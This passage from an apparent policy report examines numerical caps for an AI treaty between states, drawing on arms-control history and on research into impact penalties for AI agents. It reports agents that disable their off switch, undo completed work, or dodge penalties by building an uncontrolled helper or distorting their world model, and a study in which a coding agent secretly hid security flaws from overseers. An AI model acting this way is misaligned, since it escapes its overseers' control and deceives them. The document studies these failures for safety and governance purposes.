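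The courts may overturn the repeal. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, dissented, arguing that Congress set the figure in 2004, after the FCC had tried to raise it to 45 per cent, and that only Congress can change it. The FCC replies that Congress only told it to modify its own rule, and that it may modify the rule again. Butts (2026), in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*, reports that a coalition of unions and nonprofits has asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco to suspend the repeal while it considers their challenge. Jacobson (2026), in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*, reports that two industry groups have brought similar challenges in Washington.

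An AI treaty could easily repeat the mistake made with the UHF discount. If it counted chips rented abroad at half weight, because a foreign host can cut off its tenant, a state capped at two million chips could use four million by renting them all abroad. The discount would make sense only while hosts could still cut off their tenants. Drafters could make every weight expire unless both sides renewed it.

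### Seabed mining

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea caps the share of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction that a state can hold under licences to explore and mine for polymetallic nodules. These are lumps of rock rich in metals such as nickel and cobalt. The International Seabed Authority's *Monopolization of activities in the Area* (2014) quotes two limits on what a state may already hold, directly or through companies it sponsors, when it backs a new application. The first is 120,000 square kilometres, or 30 per cent of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle around the proposed site. The second is 2 per cent of all the seabed open to such mining. If several states sponsor a consortium, only a proportional part of its holding counts towards each state's limits.

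By 2014 the International Seabed Authority had never applied either limit. It could not calculate 2 per cent of the area, because coastal states had not finished establishing where their own seabed ended. The Authority may also approve an application above the limits if it decides that no monopoly would result, but its regulations do not define a monopoly. For two other kinds of mineral deposit, its members could not agree on a numerical rule for affiliated applicants and settled for a general judgement about monopoly. The Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026) shows that its rules for commercial mining were still a draft in June 2026, so the cap has not yet been tested by an industry that wants to exceed it.

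Negotiators on AI would have the same problem with the total. Estimates of the world's compute around the start of 2026 were 15 million and 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 10 per cent cap would have allowed either 1.5 million or 2 million. The total is even less certain for market share, because private companies don't have to publish their sales.

### Control without ownership

Caps on ownership miss much of the power that states have over infrastructure. In 2020 the United States barred factories anywhere from using American equipment or software to make Huawei's chips without a licence. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with its factories in Taiwan, still stopped supplying Huawei that September. In 2022, new American rules led equipment makers to withdraw their engineers from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker that owned its factory and the machines in it.

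Owning part of an undersea cable or satellite network doesn't guarantee control over it. Companies from several countries may own a cable together, but the state where it comes ashore can disconnect it, and few ships can repair it. A foreign army may own its Starlink terminals, but SpaceX decides where they work.

A cap on control could limit K_ij, the fraction of state j's use of a good or service that state i could halt within, say, thirty days. A treaty might keep K_ij below 50 per cent for cloud computing or refined metals. State j can measure this best because it knows its own contracts, stocks and alternatives. But if it published accurate figures, it would reveal to its rival where it was vulnerable.

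Cloud computing is the fastest service to cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. The customer was Indian, the supplier American and the sanctions European, so no one could have predicted the interruption from a table of who owns which data centres.

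Many governments now support "sovereign AI" projects to reduce this kind of exposure. These projects accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states seem to own most of them. A country that rents all its compute can lose access to it within hours. Owning chips protects a country for a while, because if its supplier stops selling, the chips it has keep working and it loses only growth. A country that would have expanded its compute 2.5-fold in a year, the recent industry rate, would end that year with 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had.

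Raw materials fall between these extremes, because buyers hold stocks that eventually run out. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside motors and hard drives. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them, and within weeks some foreign car factories had to pause production. The Council of the EU's *Critical raw materials* reports that China is still developing its export controls.

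The EU has responded by capping its own dependence. Under its Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, no single outside country should supply more than 65 per cent of the EU's yearly consumption of any strategic raw material by 2030. The limit applies at each relevant stage of processing, which matters for a metal such as cobalt, mostly mined in Congo and refined in China. When the European Commission proposed the act, China supplied 97 per cent of the EU's magnesium. The Council of the EU describes the limit and the act's other benchmarks (10 per cent of consumption mined in the EU, 40 per cent processed there and 25 per cent recycled) as non-binding. In December 2025 the Commission adopted a plan to speed up progress.

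The benchmark's great advantage is that a buyer can adopt it without the supplier's consent. Its weakness is that a supplier's share is only part of the danger. If a buyer gets a fraction x of its supply from one country, needs r months to replace it and holds m months' worth in stock, a cutoff leaves it short by

x × r − m

months' supply. At 65 per cent, with 18 months to find new sources and three months in stock, the shortfall is 8.7 months' supply. Reducing the share to 30 per cent would cut that to 2.4. The buyer could also keep buying 65 per cent from the same country and store nearly 12 months' supply, which would remove the shortfall altogether.

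### When a company counts as its state

Existing caps differ in how they assign companies to an owner or a state. The bank and television rules add up everything under common control. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) makes a state responsible for seabed companies that have its nationality, or that it or its nationals effectively control. In Epoch AI's data on chip owners, "China" means companies based in China and does not imply that the government owns the chips.

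The most relevant test for a treaty against domination is whether a government can make a company act against the company's commercial interest. The American government stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, without owning the company. By that test, nearly all the foreign business of American AI companies counts as America's, and nearly all the foreign business of Chinese AI companies counts as China's. The American government might reply that its control is weaker than the Chinese government's because American companies can take it to court. That may be true, but giving a lower weight to companies with legal protection would be another UHF discount, and China would be unlikely to accept it.

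Some assets would count toward several states at once. An advanced factory in Taiwan needs American tools and software and Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States could each disrupt it. The seabed rule for consortia would divide the factory among them. But if each state can stop the whole factory, each fully controls its output, and their shares add up to 300 per cent. A cap on each state's control could still work in this case, but the HHI could not because it requires shares that add up to 100 per cent.

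### Governments that want a bigger share

A cap on market share would require governments to abandon a goal they openly pursue. David Sacks, then an AI adviser to Donald Trump, proposed judging each export control by asking "What maximizes our global market share?", according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. Sacks feared that within five years much of the developing world would run on Huawei's computers and DeepSeek's models. The article opposes a bill that would give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips, partly because export restrictions encourage China and others to design products with no American technology, which American controls would not cover.

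A market share cap could also worsen the balance of compute by concentrating more of it in the capped state. Suppose American companies sell 40 units of chips a year at home and 50 abroad, while Chinese companies sell 10 units in the same foreign markets, so that the American share there is 83 per cent. A cap of 60 per cent would force American companies to cut their foreign sales to 15 units. If they sold the other 35 at home, the United States would get 75 units a year instead of 40, and the foreign markets would get 25 instead of 60. Any treaty that caps market share would therefore need to cap compute too.

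Some supporters of open trade would rather have no cap, arguing that states restrain each other better when each can hurt the other by cutting off something vital. A cutoff takes effect quickly and needs no inspectors, since the buyer knows at once when deliveries stop. There is some evidence for this from the spring of 2025, when the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China while China was holding back rare earths. By early July both governments had eased these restrictions as part of a trade truce.

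That episode also shows the limits of the argument. Each side exploited the other's dependence before either showed restraint, and both then had more reason to become self-sufficient. China's reluctance to let in H200 chips and the EU's 65 per cent benchmark are both attempts to reduce their dependence. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. Japan got most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. That December, Japan went to war rather than give up its conquests.

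Dependence would restrain both sides only if it were roughly equal and lasted. A treaty could try to preserve it by setting a minimum level of purchases instead of a cap. For example, China might agree to buy at least 30 per cent of its new AI chips from American companies, and the United States to buy at least 30 per cent of its magnets from China. Customs records and company accounts would show fairly well whether each side was buying what it had promised. But stockpiles would weaken the arrangement, since the United States could buy its 30 per cent every year and quietly store enough magnets to do without China for two years.

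## Impact measures for AI agents, applied to a state

Caps on chips, market share and infrastructure each limit one source of a state's power. A more ambitious treaty would cap the total change that a state's AI makes to the world, by whatever means. Nobody has drafted such a cap. The closest work is on single AI agents, whose designers, like treaty drafters, can't list every act they want to forbid. A designer can tell a robot not to break a vase, but can't list everything else in the house that it should leave alone. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have therefore looked for one general penalty for changing the world more than a task requires.

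### Comparing worlds with and without an AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that an agent should maximise

U = u − μR

where u measures success at its task, R measures how much it changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no amount of extra success could pay for an enormous impact.

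R compares the world in which the AI runs with one in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. Every action disturbs atoms everywhere, so a complete comparison would always find a difference. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X means that the AI is on, and V is one possible set of values for all these facts, then

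R = max over V of |P(V given X) − P(V given not X)|

Suppose R is calculated from only one fact, whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher. If the chance is 50 per cent without the AI and 52 per cent with it, R is 0.02. If the AI has seized the exchange and is certain to push it up, R is 0.5. The hope is that an AI taking over the world could not keep the probabilities of billions of such facts close to what they would otherwise have been.

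The formula counts only the changes the AI can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and so tips a very close election. They would still call this low impact, because many other minor events could have tipped the same election.

Armstrong and Levinstein also saw difficulties in using the formula. A designer could start with a μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful, but one small step might take the AI straight from useless to dangerous. Several low-impact AIs can also have a large impact together. In one example, two AIs each supply one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each acts as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss whatever coordinate it supplied, but together they deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein designed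 this combination deliberately to get useful work from low-impact AIs, but they list unplanned combinations among the known risks.

### Counting the options an agent removes

Billions of facts are hard to choose and harder to predict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked instead at what an agent can still do after it acts. Their measure takes every possible state of the agent's surroundings and asks how much harder it has become to reach:

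d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here R is reachability. It is 1 for a state the agent is already in, lower for states that take longer to reach, and 0 for states it can never reach. Suppose an agent could have put a room into ten arrangements. If we ignore how long each takes, pushing a box into a corner and being unable to get it out may lose four of them, for a score of 0.4. If pushing the box along the wall loses only one, the score is 0.1. A simpler rule based only on whether the agent could restore the original room would score both pushes the same, and would give breaking a hundred vases the same score as breaking one.

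The exact measure requires a value for every pair of environment states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider unworkable in anything more complex than a gridworld, a tiny simulated world of squares. It also counts only lost options, so an agent that acquires a great deal of power while keeping its old options open would score zero.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of all states with a small set of test goals and counted gains as well as losses. For each test goal i, Q_i(a) is the most the agent could achieve on that goal after taking action a, and Q_i(∅) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. The impact of the action is

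impact(a) = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)| / Σ Q_i(∅)

and the agent's reward for the action falls by λ times this impact, where λ plays the same role as μ.

Suppose three test goals would be worth 4, 5 and 6 if the agent did nothing, and 8, 5 and 9 if it took an action. The changes of 4, 0 and 3 add up to 7, and the values after doing nothing add up to 15, so the impact is 7/15, or about 0.47. With a λ of 0.67, the usual setting in the experiments, the agent would lose about 0.31 in reward for taking the action. It would do so only if the action were worth at least that much more than doing nothing.

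This formula penalises gaining resources because they raise an agent's average ability across goals, which is called power in Turner's later theorems. An agent that acquired enough money or computing power to double its prospects on all three goals would have an impact of 1. The test goals don't have to include the one people care about, since gaining resources or wrecking the surroundings affects almost any goal.

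Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable because it might do so by avoiding shutdown. If someone will switch the agent off when it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any of its test goals. Disabling the switch makes it better able to achieve all of them, so a formula that counted only losses would not penalise that action.

### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

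The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds. In three of them, the agent had to reach a goal square without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person or disabling its own off switch. In the fourth, it earned its reward by rescuing a vase before it reached the end of a conveyor belt, and failed if it put the vase back on the belt. In the fifth, it had to leave alone a pallet that was on its way to a person. Each trial used 30 randomly generated test goals. The experimenters gave 1 point for completing the task and deducted 2 for causing the side effect, but the agent never saw that deduction.

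| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
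| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Even five random test goals were enough for good results, but the full version planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, disabled the off switch. When λ was above 1, agents never finished a task that ended the episode, because ending it reduced the score they could achieve on every test goal to zero.

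In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved their tests to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, had concluded that impact measures needed more research before they could handle worlds that large and changeable. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and its instructions did not mention the green patterns nearby. The experimenters scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent. A neural network generated a single test goal from random exploration.

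| Task | Side effects compared with an agent without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28 per cent | higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63 per cent | lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39 per cent | 11 per cent higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75 per cent | about the same |

These are good results for a goal that had nothing to do with green cells, but they are uneven. Agents given a cruder penalty, for any change from the starting state, caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks but usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random. Using four or eight test goals gave worse results than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. The agent stopped moving when the penalty was too high.

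### How the measures go wrong

Most of the failures in the gridworlds come from the baseline, the world that the formula compares with the real one. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld of a sushi restaurant, in which a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt.

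If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. In the vase test, the agent collected its reward for saving the vase and then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. But some undoing is welcome. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, give the example of a robot that should close a door after opening it to fetch groceries. They are more worried about a machine that reverses something it did long ago, after people have come to rely on the result.

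The full version of attainable utility preservation avoids both problems by resetting its baseline at every step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. This works badly when stopping is dangerous. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

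A capable agent can also avoid the penalty by building a helper, because the formula measures what the agent itself could achieve. If it builds a machine that ignores its orders and is free to pursue the main task, the agent's own test goals can stay at 4, 5 and 6 throughout, so the impact is zero. The agent can then do nothing for ever without incurring a penalty, whatever the machine does. Naiff and Goel explain that this works only if the agent gives up control, since an obedient machine would add to the agent's own abilities. They also note that persuading a person to do the work would work just as well. The method doesn't avoid penalties for becoming less able, only those for becoming more able, and it fails against Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, which is based on facts about the world regardless of who changed them.

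Turner wrote in 2022 that this research reduces an agent's impact but offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

### Newer work on language models and hidden information

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that regulators can't readily apply impact measures to advanced agents, because the measures require someone to observe the state of the environment and advanced agents work in settings too open for that. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem mathematically by applying the penalty to the change in what the agent expects, given what it has seen, so the agent need not know the true state of the world. The agent still needs a model of how the world works, and the paper contains proofs but no experiments.

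*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language models by replacing the test goals with the opinions of weaker models. In one experiment, a coding agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. In about half the cases, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers scored every fix, and the penalty depended on how far a fix's scores were from those of the smallest fix. The weight of the penalty rose whenever a flawed fix got through and fell slightly when one did not.

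When the target was 5 per cent, flawed fixes got through 5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the system always chose the most thorough fix. But it also solved fewer problems, 14 per cent instead of 29. This is the strongest evidence so far that something like an impact penalty can restrain a modern AI system. However, the method learns from repeated, visible failures, and Overman and Bayati caution that it suits extremely rare catastrophes less well. This limitation matters for states because a bid for dominance might happen only once.

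Other researchers now test behaviour directly, without a formula. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals not mentioned in their instructions.

### What changes when the agent is a country

None of this research deals with treaties, so applying it to states is inference. The natural way to apply it is to treat all of a state's AI systems as one agent. Impact would then be the difference between the actual world and the same world without that state's AI. Assessing the systems together matters because, if ten of them can each do the same job, removing any one would change nothing, so each may look harmless when assessed alone.

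Nobody can observe what the world would be like without a state's AI, whereas the SafeLife experimenters could run their game again without the agent. Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing a country that adopted it with a mix of similar countries that did not. That would be little help here, because American or Chinese AI affects every country that might serve as a comparison.

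Each of the baselines from the gridworlds also has a problem when applied between states. If the baseline were the world on the day the treaty was signed, a state would be answerable for elections, droughts and its rival's own growth. If the baseline were a world in which the state had never had AI, the comparison would become more speculative every year, and a state near its limit could improve its score by withdrawing a medicine that its AI had discovered. If the baseline were what would happen if the state switched off its AI today, other states' dependence on that AI would hide harm. For example, if a neighbour's power grid would fail without the AI, a deliberate blackout would look no worse than the baseline.

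*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another reference point, proposed in 2021, in which an agent always hands its decisions to a human. For a state, this would mean comparing its AI with people doing the same jobs. This avoids the imaginary blackout, but the parties would have to agree on how well those people would have done.

### Choosing the goals

Useful work often has a large impact. Suppose negotiators test a state's ability to pursue five goals: treating disease, growing food, producing goods, winning a regional war and surviving a nuclear exchange. Without AI, the state scores 10 on each, for a total of 50. Its AI finds a cure that raises the score for treating disease to 20 and, because workers are healthier, the score for producing goods to 12. The total gain is 12, so the impact is 12/50, or 0.24. A missile defence system that raises the score for surviving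 a nuclear exchange to 16 has an impact of 6/50, or 0.12. A cap of 0.2 would forbid the cure but allow the missile defence.

If the negotiators tested only the two military goals, the cure would score zero and the missile defence 0.30 (6/20). The choice of goals therefore determines what the treaty forbids, and each government would favour goals on which its rival's AI makes the most difference. Random test goals work in a gridworld because the designer has no stake in which ones are drawn. Governments would know in advance which goals suited them, and would probably dispute how the goals were drawn.

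An impact measure can avoid penalising the cure by penalising only harmful changes, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does for a single agent. Rival states would then argue about what counts as harm. The United States might call an American missile shield purely defensive, while China would see it as a threat to its ability to retaliate.

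Dividing by the total also favours the stronger side. The division is meant to keep the units of the test goals from mattering, but it makes the limit proportional to what a state can already do. Under a cap of 0.2, a state whose goals add up to 50 may change them by 10, while one whose goals add up to 15 may change them by 3.

### Who caused what, and who does the sums

Even if the parties agreed that something had changed, they would still have to decide whose AI had changed it. An American model might run on chips in Malaysia for a French company that uses it to undercut a Chinese competitor. One way to measure a state's impact is to ask what would be different without its AI. By this measure, neither state has any impact if American and Chinese systems would each have discovered the same drug, but each is responsible for the whole discovery if it needed both systems.

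A state could hand advanced systems to an ally or a company that it doesn't command, much as an AI agent can build a helper that ignores its orders. Investigators would miss the result if they measured only the state's own abilities. They could detect it by measuring facts about the world, but only if they could trace those facts back to the state.

The timing also differs. An agent's designer can compute the penalty during training, before the agent acts in the real world, and can adjust its weight until the agent behaves as intended. A treaty partner sees only what has already happened and has to infer the cause, perhaps years later. It can't tell from an election result whether an AI foresaw its effect on the vote or was only doing an ordinary task. By the time it had enough evidence of a very large impact, the state responsible might be too strong to punish.

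The states could instead require every developer to build the penalty into its systems. Each state would then have to inspect the other's training code, as with a perplexity limit, and trust the model of the world that each system uses to predict its own impact. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent has an incentive to change that model so that its actions seem less important than they are. A government preparing its own forecast would have the same incentive to understate the importance of its actions.

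### Narrower limits on what happens to a rival

A less ambitious cap would consider only the rival's position instead of the whole world. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. So does the method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which rewards an agent for staying able to do tasks it may receive later. The 2026 paper instead requires the agent to first keep the situation of the party it might harm acceptable, and to pursue its own objective only within that limit. This order would suit a treaty better than a penalty would, because a state that expected to gain enough from dominance would accept the penalty.

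A treaty could turn this into a score for losses:

loss = Σ max(Q_i without the other's AI − Q_i with it, 0) / Σ Q_i without it

where the Q_i are now the rival's abilities. If they were worth 4, 5 and 6 and the other state's AI reduced the last one to 3, the loss would be 3/15, or 0.2. A cure that helped both countries would cost nothing. The formula still needs an imaginary baseline, however, and a government would have good reason to exaggerate how well it would otherwise have done.

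A fixed floor requires neither a baseline nor a finding of who caused the change. Suppose each side must remain able to retaliate with at least 150 nuclear warheads after a surprise attack. If better AI tracking of submarines cut the number of warheads one side could expect to keep from 200 to 120, that side would fall below the floor regardless of who had built the sensors, and the two sides would have to restore it. But the estimate would depend on secrets about both forces, and neither government could explain how it reached its figure without helping the other target its weapons.

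The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 protected each side's ability to retaliate by limiting missile defences. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and neither had to publish how many of its own warheads would survive an attack. The United States withdrew in 2002. An AI treaty could limit similar quantities that bear directly on a rival's security, such as the number of sensors that can track its submarines, though some of the relevant improvements would be in software.

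Nayebi's design includes a general impact penalty, but it protects a working off switch separately and gives that protection higher priority. States could likewise single out a few systems that must keep working, such as early-warning satellites and the links between leaders and their nuclear forces. The state that owns such a system notices an interruption at once and can measure it in minutes, though establishing who was responsible may still take weeks.

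Broad measures of impact might work better as a trigger for talks than as a limit. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sorts agents into four levels, from those that only observe to those that can reshape their environment across many dimensions. These levels are far too coarse for a cap on the United States or China, but a state could agree to notify its rival before deploying a system at the top level. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more readily about what is impactful than about what is good. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland impactful. They suggest treating an act as impactful if anyone affected considers it so. If one government scored a new system at 0.1 and the other at 0.4, the higher figure would count. This would give each side a veto over the other's progress if high scores led to bans, but if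 they led only to talks, a false alarm would just mean an unnecessary meeting.

Some theoretical work also supports limiting what AI can do instead of what it does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that pursue an imperfect description of what people want. In its model, such an agent causes a catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable, unless the description is astronomically detailed. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still improve on the present. The result covers only a single agent and does not establish how much capability is safe. If it also holds for states, capping chips or the size of training runs would reduce harmful effects without anyone having to measure them.

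## How numerical limits are got round, by states and by capable AI

Under a cap on chips, rivals can count chips instead of measuring a state's whole impact on the world, but the count doesn't fully capture what they fear. Bans also leave gaps. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915 was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters. A cap on each army's stock of chlorine would have covered both methods, but not the phosgene and mustard gas that armies used later.

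### Building what the treaty does not count

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known outcome cap between rivals. It capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Any other warship could be no larger than 10,000 tons and carry no gun above 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many of these ships a navy could build.

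Admirals rushed to build cruisers just inside that limit (American Foreign Relations, *Arms Control and Disarmament*). The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the conference with creating the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, so the maximum size had become the standard one. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) cites the historian Sadao Asada's finding that Japan's heavy cruisers were faster and more heavily armed than America's. The Japanese navy meant them to stand in for battleships.

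Negotiators failed to cap cruisers at Geneva in 1927, largely because Britain and the United States disagreed about the ships' size, guns and numbers, but they succeeded in London in 1930. The cruiser figures below come from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

| Total tonnage allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60 per cent |
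| Heavy cruisers, 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60 per cent |
| Light cruisers, 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70 per cent |

Japan designed warships around the new caps. A cruiser counted as light if its guns were no larger than 6.1 inches, so Japan built the Mogami class with fifteen guns of that size and fitted 8-inch guns once the treaties had lapsed. The London treaty also did not limit the total tonnage of surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built small torpedo boats and armed them heavily. Designing a ship around a treaty can make it worse, and one of these boats, the *Tomozuru*, carried so many weapons that it capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of the crew.

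Substitution was a harder problem for nuclear negotiators. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the SALT I agreement of 1972 froze long-range missile launchers at 2,348 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States, but did not cover bombers. Its protocol, available on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website, let the Soviet Union have up to 950 launchers on submarines and the United States up to 710, if they retired older launchers.

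The United States had added no launchers since 1967, but it was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from May of that year, projected that warheads on Minuteman missiles would rise from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any added launchers. That matches the force the United States later deployed, with three warheads on each of 550 missiles and one on each of another 450. By common estimates, America's strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to over 9,000 in 1979, and the Soviet Union's from about 2,500 to 5,000.

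SALT I did not cause this increase, since the United States had begun deploying such missiles in 1970. It counted launchers, and neither side needed more of them. Later treaties gradually counted more than launchers.

| Treaty | What it limited | What it left out or undercounted |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers | Warheads, bombers |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | Launchers, bombers, warheads per missile | Total warheads |
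| START I (1991) | Launchers, bombers, an assumed number of warheads for each | Stored warheads, many bomber weapons |
| New START (2010) | Launchers, bombers, actual warheads on missiles | Stored warheads, most bomber weapons, short-range weapons |

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Costlow suggests that the treaty's caps may also have shifted Russia's efforts towards intermediate-range missiles and short-range nuclear weapons. This is uncertain because American intelligence officials traced Russia's banned intermediate-range missile to the mid-2000s, before New START. However, START I already limited long-range weapons at that time.

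A cap reduces a state's power less when the state can easily replace what is capped with something that isn't. Suppose a state divides a budget of 100 between chips and everything else, and its power is the square root of the product of the two amounts. It does best by spending 50 on each, which gives it a power of 50. If a treaty halves its spending on chips to 25 and it spends the other 75 elsewhere, its power falls to √(25 × 75), or about 43, a drop of only 13 per cent. The drop would range from 50 per cent if nothing could replace chips to zero if other spending could replace them perfectly.

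Extra warheads were close to a perfect replacement for extra launchers, because warheads destroy the targets, but cruisers were a much poorer replacement for battleships. Similarly, in AI, better software can replace many of the chips in a training run, but a state that wants to run ten million copies of a model still needs hardware for all of them.

### Reporting less than was built

The Washington treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each navy told the others the displacement of its new ships, fully equipped but without fuel, and the others had to trust the figure. 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race* says that Japan relied on this secrecy to build ships slightly larger than the treaty allowed.

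Germany was not a party because, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference, the organisers thought the Treaty of Versailles had already settled its disarmament. In 1935 Germany accepted a cap from Britain that limited its fleet to 35 per cent of British tonnage. The Nuremberg tribunal's record, reproduced by the French history site PHDN, says that Germany falsified the displacement of its capital ships by 20 per cent. It declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced about 41,000. If every ship in a fleet is a fifth heavier than declared, a 35 per cent cap allows a fleet with 42 per cent of the other side's tonnage.

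Democracies also interpret the rules in their own favour. The Washington treaty allowed each navy to convert two unfinished ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, displaced about 36,000 tons each. The US Navy justified the excess by citing a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to their existing capital ships. It still counted each carrier as 33,000 tons towards its total.

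These errors were at most a fifth, because a navy could lie about a battleship's weight but could hardly hide the ship. With chips, an inspector who opens a rack can count its contents almost exactly, but a state could leave an entire server room out of its declaration.

### Holding arms in other places and other hands

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped alliances as well as states. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters in Europe, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023). The Soviet Union would have gained nothing by handing its tanks to Poland, because they would still have counted towards the Warsaw Pact's limit.

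A second limit held any one state to about a third of the two alliances' combined total. For tanks that was 13,300, according to an analysis of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website, so the Soviet Union could have up to two thirds of its alliance's allowance. An AI treaty could similarly cap the combined compute of the United States and its allies, and also cap the American share. It would then matter much less whether an American company built its next data centre in Texas or in Canada.

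The Soviet Union found other ways round the CFE limits. Before signing, it moved more than 50,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. It then transferred three army divisions to its navy and argued that their equipment no longer counted. After other governments objected, Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count that equipment and to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons it had moved east. To prevent similar evasion, a cap on compute would need to cover all of a state's territory and both its military and civilian chips.

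The alliances were a poor basis for a lasting rule. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect, and several of its members later joined NATO. A revised version in 1999 replaced the alliance limits with national ones, but NATO governments refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova.

The Washington treaty also covered warships built for or transferred to other countries. A party could not give or sell a warship to a foreign navy, or build one for a non-party that exceeded the treaty's limits. If it went to war, it could not seize a warship it was building for another country. The AI equivalent of this wartime clause would stop a government at war from taking over foreign-owned data centres on its soil, but few governments would keep that promise. It would be safer to count those chips towards the host's cap from the start. None of these clauses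 covers a system that a state hands to a partner it does not control. Such a handover also defeats some impact measures.

### Leaving the treaty

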